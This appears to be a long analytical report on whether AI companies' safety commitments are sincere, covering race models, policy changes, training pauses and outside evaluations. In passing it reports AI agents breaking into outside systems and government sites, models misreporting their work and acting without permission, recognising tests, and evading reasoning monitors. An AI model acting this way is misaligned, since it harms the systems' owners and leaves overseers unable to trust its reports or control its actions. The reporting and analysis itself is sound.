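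The companies have also helped to make the premise true, because each new one gave the existing ones another competitor that would build the technology if they didn't. Fear of DeepMind was probably a major reason why Altman and Musk started OpenAI, and Anthropic and xAI followed. The founders can't all have been right that AI would be safer with their own company in the lead.

### The race to the top

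A careful company could make AI safer by building the most dangerous models itself, or by getting its competitors to copy its precautions. Anthropic puts most weight on copying, which it calls a "race to the top". Its main attempt to start one was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework from an AI company. The policy required Anthropic to add stricter safeguards if a model gained certain dangerous abilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

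Anthropic (2026) points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly similar to its Responsible Scaling Policy within months, and that some companies now use filters like Anthropic's to block questions about biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 other companies with frameworks and says these documents served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is good evidence that a competitive company can influence others, although a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by holding back a model.

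Anthropic admits that another part of its plan failed. It had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a dangerous threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But once its models could pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, and it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more. The results of such studies remained ambiguous, and better models were available by the time the studies finished.

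The main objection to the race to the top is that each company that joins to make the race safer also speeds it up. To see what this objection depends on, suppose, using invented numbers, that without Anthropic the first company to build a very powerful AI would have a 30% chance of causing a disaster. If Anthropic were first, the chance would be only 10%, and if it joins the race, it has a one-in-four chance of being first.

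| Effect of Anthropic on the other companies | Their chance of disaster if first | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| They copy its precautions | 20% | 17.5% |
| None | 30% | 25% |
| They hurry to stay ahead of it | 40% | 32.5% |

Anthropic makes the world safer in this example as long as it doesn't push the others' risk above about 37%. Because one of the others will probably be first, Anthropic's effect on them matters more than its own carefulness, but it is also much harder to measure. Anthropic can point to the frameworks that competitors copied, and its critics can point to the models that competitors rushed out to match Claude, but nobody can observe what those competitors would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

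Governments face a similar problem. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the common view that a country should race whatever its opponent does, partly because racing makes the opponent more likely to race too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a contest between the United States and China would leave less time and money for alignment work and encourage secrecy. Amodei's fear of authoritarian AI may be justified, but a Chinese official could make the same argument for speeding up.

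### Staying competitive, and the cost of waiting

The third premise has some force. A company with outdated models can't study how the newest ones fail, and legislators may take less notice of it. But the premise can excuse almost anything. Every safeguard that reduces sales also reduces influence, so a company could give up its precautions one at a time, telling itself each time that it was preserving its ability to do good. To guard against this, it would need to say in advance what it would refuse to do even if refusing meant losing its position.

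Amodei has a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with money. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei survived an early-stage cancer that would not have been treatable fifty years ago.

Whether the benefits of AI justify going fast depends on how much risk a delay would remove. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI could prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 30 million more deaths. But if the delay also cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save more than 80 million lives on average, without counting future generations. The lives lost and saved would be equal if the delay cut the risk by a little under 0.4 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is below 0.01%, as Yann LeCun does, should therefore want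 to go fast, and someone with Amodei's estimate should be willing to wait if the delay would reduce the risk enough.

### A model of the race

Well-meaning companies can end up taking risks that none of them wants. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how. The paper was written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute two years before OpenAI existed.

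In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster, so a level of 0.4 means a 60% chance of disaster.

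A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 minus its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks another team's success would be as bad as a disaster. Musk wrote something close to this about DeepMind in 2016.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, both know this, and their enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, its score is 0.4. If the second team accepts defeat, it has a 40% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5, which is worth 0.2 on average. To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would lower its expected payoff to just under 0.2, so it has no reason to cut.

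If the leader tried to be safer and chose 0.5, the second team could win with a safety level of just under 0.3. That would be better for it than accepting defeat, which would then be worth 0.25, so it would cut its safety and the leader would have to respond. The leader therefore can't keep its safety level above 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%, although both teams would be better off if the leader could take more care without losing.

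The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so here it is 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster drops to 20% with the same teams and technology. At the original level of enmity, a lead of 0.5 would have made the race completely safe.

In this model, races are therefore more dangerous when they are close. The R Street Institute sees close competition among AI companies, which is probably good for customers but would be bad for safety if the model is right.

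Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the average risk when each team's capability is random. The table applies their formulas to capabilities ranging from 0 to 1, so the strongest possible team could take every precaution and still match the weakest possible team taking none.

| Enmity | Number of teams | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
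|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is always lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a competitor is close behind has a reason to neglect safety. AI companies can do little to avoid knowing where they stand, since testers rank every major model soon after its release. Secrecy would also make it harder for them to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

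More teams mean more danger in every row of this table. The exception is when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, because the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak. Otherwise the model supports the claim that each new AI company makes the race more dangerous.

### What the model leaves out

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure an AI company's lead or enmity on a scale from 0 to 1.

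The model also gives every team the same values, which leaves out the difference Anthropic says exists between itself and its competitors. In the model, a team's safety depends only on how far ahead it is and how much it would hate to lose. A company that refused to go below a certain level of safety, whatever its competitors did, might lose the race, but it couldn't win by being careless. To believe that Anthropic is such a company, we would need to see it accept losses that its competitors would not.

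In the model, precautions always slow a team down, but real companies sometimes gain from them. For example, a method that stops an AI agent from lying about its work makes the agent both safer and easier to sell. The model also doesn't include customers, courts or governments.

It also has a single race with a single winner. Real companies release new models every few weeks or months and can learn from incidents like July's before anything worse happens. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a more realistic version would let events unfold over time and allow for uncertain information and different levels of enmity between teams. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms change speed at any moment. Both may still race indefinitely, although faster progress in safety makes slowing down more likely.

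People playing for small stakes seem to respond to competitors. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put participants in pairs and had them choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Each unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps, compared with one step for a safe choice, and paid more immediately. But it also raised the player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players didn't know when the race would end, because after the fifth round it had a one-in-five chance of stopping each time.

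The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that those who disliked risk would make fewer unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. The 60% and 90% groups did not differ significantly, and players often made unsafe choices even at 90%. When the researchers later looked for other patterns, they found that an unsafe choice by one player nearly doubled the odds that the other would make one in the next round.

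Their title emphasises falling behind, but the evidence for that is weaker. The effect of falling behind depended on what the player had just done, and was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after seeing the data, someone should repeat the experiment before we rely on these patterns. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI company puts everyone else at risk too.

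### Rules that bend when competitors do

AI companies are under financial pressure to keep up with their competitors. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion over five years on expanding AI. The developers will have to earn a profit on their share of that spending, while customers can switch to open-weight models that are often cheaper to run.

Some companies planned for this pressure in their safety frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examined the frameworks of thirteen organisations. At least six (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) judged a model's risk partly by comparing the model with what others had released, although the wording at Microsoft and Amazon was vague. Such a company may weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a similar model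 with weaker ones.

OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025, allowing it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

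One reasonable argument for these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from a competitor's unguarded model, guarding your own may prevent very little harm. Williams and colleagues reply that a company can seldom be sure how capable or well protected a competitor's model is, since it struggles to judge even its own. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of people using poorly protected models. And several companies could each make a change that seemed too small to matter, when together they could matter. The researchers find it hard to imagine a regulator letting an aviation company relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

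OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer is a useful limit. If two companies both made it, they couldn't keep undercutting each other, because the less careful one couldn't use the clause. But a single careless company with a good enough model could still lead all the others to weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly better than its own.

Companies have both broadened and narrowed these clauses. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic extended this to cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its precautions might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed that line in September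 but kept a narrower one about security. The clauses show that the companies expected competitive pressure, but not that any of them has given in to it.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026, when a new version of its policy dropped what people had understandably taken as a promise to pause if necessary. The company had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

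The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July gives the third premise as the reason. If one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before anyone had tested it.

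Besides competition, another reason was that the old policy seemed to require some safeguards that no single company could put in place. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Williams and Freund add that the old rules gave Anthropic a motive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous threshold, because doing so could have led to enormous costs or a pause.

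The new policy keeps the existing safeguards, requires regular public reports on risk, and commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. Both involve models that could roughly replace a large, first-rate research team or dramatically speed up its work. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If competitors have such models and can all make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

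In a close race against careless competitors, where Armstrong and colleagues would expect the most danger, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Its promise to be careful when it is far ahead is welcome, but in their model any developer with such a lead would be careful, however ruthless.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that some now consider any AI company's safety commitments worthless. Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They note that the old policy always had some way out, most recently in a footnote, although Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding. They disliked the change at first but came to think it was better for the company to be honest about what it would do than to make a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worry that others will use the change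 as an excuse. They also argued that if Anthropic really thought no company could act alone, it should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic's proposals of June and November 2026 have since addressed much of that criticism.

The episode is a good reason to give little weight to voluntary commitments when the company can rewrite them before they require any sacrifice. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's sincerity, because someone who believed all four premises would have made the same change. In September he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators whatever its competitors did, so he doesn't think every precaution has to wait for competitors.

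### Less time for tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent testing models for danger. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with a later model, o3. Some of the people involved said the testing had become less thorough, and sources attributed the hurry to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

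According to The Decoder, OpenAI answered that automated tests let it strike a good balance between speed and care. This explains part of the change, since computers can run thousands of test questions overnight and a company learns from testing one model how to test the next. But people need time to try unexpected things, and automated tests mostly look for dangers somebody has already thought of. The eight sources were also closer to the work than we are, although we don't know how many of them had seen both rounds of testing.

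The pace has not slowed since. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, less than a month after releasing its predecessor.

### What rewards caution?

OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel that model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra was not always honest with users about what it had done and would continue tasks without asking permission. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants the agent to tell the truth and stay within its instructions, which is also what alignment researchers want.

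Zuckerberg argues that companies already have enough incentive to be careful, and he is right about faults that customers notice. But customers don't see how a developer contains its experiments or whether it protects its models from theft. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not on sale, so pressure from customers could not have stopped them. Caution also sometimes drives customers away, as when Hugging Face turned to an open model because of Claude's safeguards.

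Liability can give companies a reason to prevent harms that customers overlook. Mills reports that President Trump, among others, expects the threat of civil or criminal penalties to keep companies careful. Suppose a month's delay would cost a developer $1 billion in sales but remove a 1% chance that its model causes $200 billion of damage. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, waiting would save it an average of $2 billion in damages, so even a completely selfish company would wait. Anthropic, valued at about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares in November, might be able to pay that much.

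But if the damage came to $15 trillion, Anthropic could lose no more than a tenth of it, so it would have a financial reason to take the danger only a tenth as seriously as it should. Victims would also have to trace the damage to Anthropic's model and, under the rule Amodei prefers, show that the company had been careless. Liability is therefore most useful for large but survivable accidents, which may well include Amodei's botnet.

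A good reputation can also be profitable. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company known for safety might earn a "trust premium", because customers, business partners and talented engineers would prefer it. Anthropic has grown very quickly while presenting itself as the careful company, but it also makes excellent models, so we can't tell how much of its success is due to trust. The anger over its withdrawn promise doesn't seem to have deterred investors much, as they eagerly bought its shares nine months later.

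Visible accidents probably do more to make companies careful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) names the Hugging Face attack as one reason for the company's more urgent work on safeguards. A much worse accident would hurt every AI company, since few customers or legislators would distinguish between them. Each developer therefore suffers only part of the harm its carelessness causes, and has good reason to want rules that restrain its competitors.

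## What have the companies given up for safety?

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced pauses and delays that they described as expensive. A sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity only if a cynical company would have refused to make it, so we need to know roughly what each pause or delay cost the company and what the company got in return. It also helps if someone outside the company can check both.

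### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced the first pause in August, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also began monitoring much more of what its models do inside the company, which adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity.

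In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* notes that this was the company's second pause in three months. In a statement on 30 November, OpenAI said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", but gave no figure.

Stopping probably put OpenAI at a disadvantage, because its competitors kept training. But it had strong reasons to stop, regardless of its views on superintelligence. Its agents had already broken into one company, and if they had broken into a government's systems, OpenAI could have faced lawsuits or worse. Its decision to stop therefore doesn't show unusual concern for safety.

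The pauses are better evidence about the danger than about OpenAI's motives. A company might exaggerate a danger in an essay, but halting its largest training run over an invented one would be strange. Outsiders couldn't see for themselves that the training had stopped, though. After the August pause, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. To him, serious preventive controls still seemed to be missing.

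### A shelved model and a postponed share sale

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September probably cost OpenAI more than delaying an unfinished model would have, because it had already paid to train this one. The company then had no new flagship to sell for about seven weeks, until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was never released, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account of how well it would have sold.

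The wait doesn't seem to have fixed the dishonesty that OpenAI gave as one reason for shelving the model. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi quotes OpenAI's finding that its new models did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this, but it released the model anyway, so it was evidently not waiting for a clear improvement in alignment.

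Postponing its share offering could cost OpenAI a lot of money, since Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its own. The postponement is easy to verify, but the reason for it is hard to know. Companies often wait when investors would pay too little, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that a sell-off in AI shares had pushed the S&P 500 into a correction by the end of November. An offering would also have required OpenAI to publish its accounts and a long list of risks. Staying private may make it easier to put safety ahead of profit, but the postponement is a sacrifice for safety only if OpenAI turned down a good price in order to do that.

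### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic has postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Anthropic is using the delay of at least six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and to better protect its models' parameters against theft. Amodei says no particular danger prompted the delay. The company is also withholding some newer models from general release until it has better filters against misuse.

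Anthropic takes in about $1.3 billion a week, so if the next model would have raised sales by 10%, the six-week delay costs the company very roughly $800 million. That is less than 0.1% of its value at the end of November, which was around $1.3 trillion.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the developer blog Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay happened. Outsiders never saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. But the post points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its share filing of 26 October, where a false statement could have legal consequences. So the delay is probably real. It also seems unlikely that Anthropic disclosed it as advertising, since it first appeared among the risks to investors.

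Protecting the model's parameters from theft also benefits shareholders, because a thief would get for free what Anthropic spent heavily to make. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of Amodei's November essay, but index funds had to buy them that day, so we can't tell how much the essay contributed.

Anthropic gives up much less with its 14-day waiting period. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Its researchers can still use the previous model. If the new one would have made their work 10% faster, they lose a little over a day's progress. Work on alignment and security is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Outsiders currently can't tell whether the company is following it, but the experiment could be useful if Anthropic published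 a record of what it used each new model for.

Anthropic had also moved staff in August, after discovering that Claude had broken into outside systems during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that around 150 product engineers went to work on security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security targets before returning to its old job. At $400,000 a year each, 150 engineers cost $5 million a month, an amount Anthropic takes in every 40 minutes. Leaving features unfinished probably cost more. But customers also want reliability and privacy, so Anthropic might have made some of these transfers anyway.

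### Sacrifices that outsiders can see

Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. In October Nathan Calvin, the critic at Encode, had listed reasons to doubt this, including $500 billion of deals for computing power. He also cited a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from that letter. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the break-ins to poor security and to two alignment problems, one of them Claude's willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

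In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi prints a long reply from Amodei, who accepted some of the criticism, including about the letter. Amodei then gave his own list, which includes Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had models of that class in February but didn't make any generally available until June. If Epoch AI is right that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, those four months used up more than half of that lead. The model was plainly finished, since selected companies were already using it, but withholding it was also very good advertising.

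Amodei's example of biological safeguards is less famous but more persuasive. Anthropic's filters are so strict that they often block harmless questions, and biologists joke about them. Competitors tell customers that their models are more permissive. Amodei particularly cares about having biologists as customers because he wants Claude to help cure diseases. The filters may protect Anthropic from lawsuits, but they annoy people who pay for Claude. Any biologist can check that the filters exist by asking Claude questions.

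The dispute with the Pentagon came to a head in February. Anthropic wanted the government to promise not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can cause a company to lose defence work. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

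Anthropic could have avoided the fight by dropping its conditions, as a company that cared only about money probably would have. Refusing may have won it admirers among customers and engineers, but it could hardly have counted on them to make up for a quarrel with the American government. The case is strong evidence that Anthropic will accept losses for some of its principles. We learn less from it about Amodei's warnings, because the dispute was about what people may do with Claude, not about whether Claude might escape human control.

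### Google DeepMind

As far as outsiders can see, Google has given up much less. Hassabis's public appeals for caution required almost no sacrifice from the company, which kept announcing new models. Zvi writes in *AI #192* that Gemini 4 Carbon came only two weeks after Gemini 4 Argon. The public couldn't use Carbon at first, but Zvi attributes that to Google's marketing rather than its caution.

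Google was also slower to disclose Gemini's break-ins. They happened in May, and Google revealed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and published its findings in July. Google may have taken expensive precautions in private, but we can't give it credit for any we don't know about.

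### November's new models

Despite this, the companies kept selling better models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the same model with different safeguards, on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI followed about a week later with GPT-6.2 Astra, its first release to meet its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Google released two models, Hydrogen and Neon, at about the same time.

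The companies are also keeping stronger models to themselves. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones. A company can withhold its most dangerous model and sell a weaker one without contradicting itself. But it gives up much less that way than by selling nothing new, and it can still use the models it withholds to help build their successors.

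### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, but he says talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

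Both accounts could be partly true. A company may be justified in dismissing people who pass trade secrets to outsiders, even if safety researchers reasonably think outsiders need some of those secrets to judge the danger. OpenAI could help settle this by letting METR describe what Korbak told it. Until then we can't say who is right, but the dismissals may have made other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, whatever OpenAI intended.

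That same week, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and said AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. Zvi notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not even especially worried about existential risk. Robinson thinks new rules won't be enough without a change in culture.

### Letting outsiders in

In September Amodei and Altman both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

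Anthropic can't block METR's findings about Anthropic's risks and incidents. It can remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can object in public without revealing what was removed. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted much more control over what reviewers published, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators still have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the risk of chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish. Zvi's *AI #195* calls OpenAI's evaluators, who arrived in November, only "somewhat embedded".

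Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors have a legal right to access, while METR depends on Anthropic's permission. Banks also get far more inspectors. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

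Krell is probably right, but outside reviewers can be useful even before they start reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its first search for break-ins by Claude missed some transcripts. Its staff found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Six people could never read that many, but Anthropic would probably have found the fourth break-in later if it hadn't been preparing to show METR its records.

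### Is METR independent?

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. That is better than the usual arrangement in accounting, where a company pays its auditor. But METR would have much less to evaluate if the companies withdrew that access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

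Critics are more worried about personal ties. TheBlaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a hostile article in a conservative outlet, points out that METR began as part of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who used to share a house with Amodei and worked with him at OpenAI. It also says METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, had close ties at university to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long worried about AI.

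These ties might make METR too kind to Anthropic, out of friendship, or too quick to see danger, because of shared beliefs. METR's harsh reviews make the second bias seem more likely, but its researchers don't always find what they expect. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which supported Amodei's case for slowing down. Zvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

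The best remedy would be a second evaluator with different friends and expectations, chosen by someone other than Anthropic. If a group of sceptics had the same access and reached the same conclusions, we could stop worrying about whether friendships or shared houses had influenced the first evaluation.

### What METR found

METR's October review examined Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its risk report, because it had agreed to do the review before it got employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

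Anthropic had argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities or be severely misaligned, and that its precautions would probably limit any harm. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. On that reasoning, the risk could grow as the models become more capable.

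METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on a different question, whether Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk was very low, but largely because of evidence that had appeared since the report. It thought the report's own evidence was inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

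In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research. Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi objects to Anthropic's decision that this model had not crossed the threshold either. Anthropic makes that decision itself, and under its current policy, admitting that a model dramatically speeds up its research could commit it to a delay.

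Readers can't fully check METR's work on this because Anthropic removed some of the findings behind its conclusions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admits in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that "we redacted a lot", and says publishing the causes of the acceleration could help others go faster too. That is a good reason to redact them, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's trade secrets.

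Anthropic's six-week delay looks small next to the acceleration. If the company stopped all research for six weeks a year and did research at twice the old pace the rest of the time, it would still improve its models almost 1.8 times as fast as before.

### Which acts are hard to explain as publicity?

| Act | Main private benefit | What outsiders can check | Does publicity explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
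| OpenAI's pauses in training | Fewer break-ins and lawsuits | Some of the incidents, but not the pauses | Poorly, but legal risk does |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Fewer unhappy customers | That the model never came out | Partly |
| OpenAI's postponed share offering | Perhaps a better price later | The postponement, but not the reason | Poorly, but market conditions might |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Protection against theft | Mostly Anthropic's own statements | Partly |
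| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Support for a law that would bind its competitors | Very little | Easily |
| Anthropic's staff transfers | A more reliable product | Very little | Partly |
| Anthropic's withholding of Mythos | Fame and eager customers | The model's abilities and its release date | Partly, despite the high cost |
| Anthropic's biological filters | Less legal risk | Any user can test them | Poorly |
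| Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Admiration from some customers and staff | Court records | Poorly |
| Anthropic's admission of METR | Credibility | METR's published reviews | Partly, though not the harsh reviews |

The biological filters and the Pentagon dispute are the hardest to explain as publicity, because Anthropic upset paying customers in one case and the government in the other. METR's October review is also hard to explain that way. Anthropic let it appear six days before filing to sell shares to the public, when a company that cared only about its image would have wanted to keep it quiet. Blocking it might have looked worse if the news had leaked, but Anthropic could have avoided that risk by never asking for the review.

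OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Its pauses may have been more expensive than anything Anthropic did this autumn, but they followed incidents that would have alarmed any company's lawyers. OpenAI could earn more trust by slowing down when nothing has gone wrong and letting METR confirm the dates.

Anthropic's better evidence comes mostly from restrictions on who may use Claude and for what. Neither company has yet shown that it would let a competitor take a lasting lead for the sake of safety.

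## Could the companies slow down together?

When OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, its competitors could continue. OpenAI says it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A coordinated slowdown, in which each developer slows down only if the others do too, is meant to solve this problem. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps explain why such a slowdown might fail even if every developer wanted it.

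### Why willing rivals may still race

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The table gives invented scores for how much each likes the result, with A's score first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

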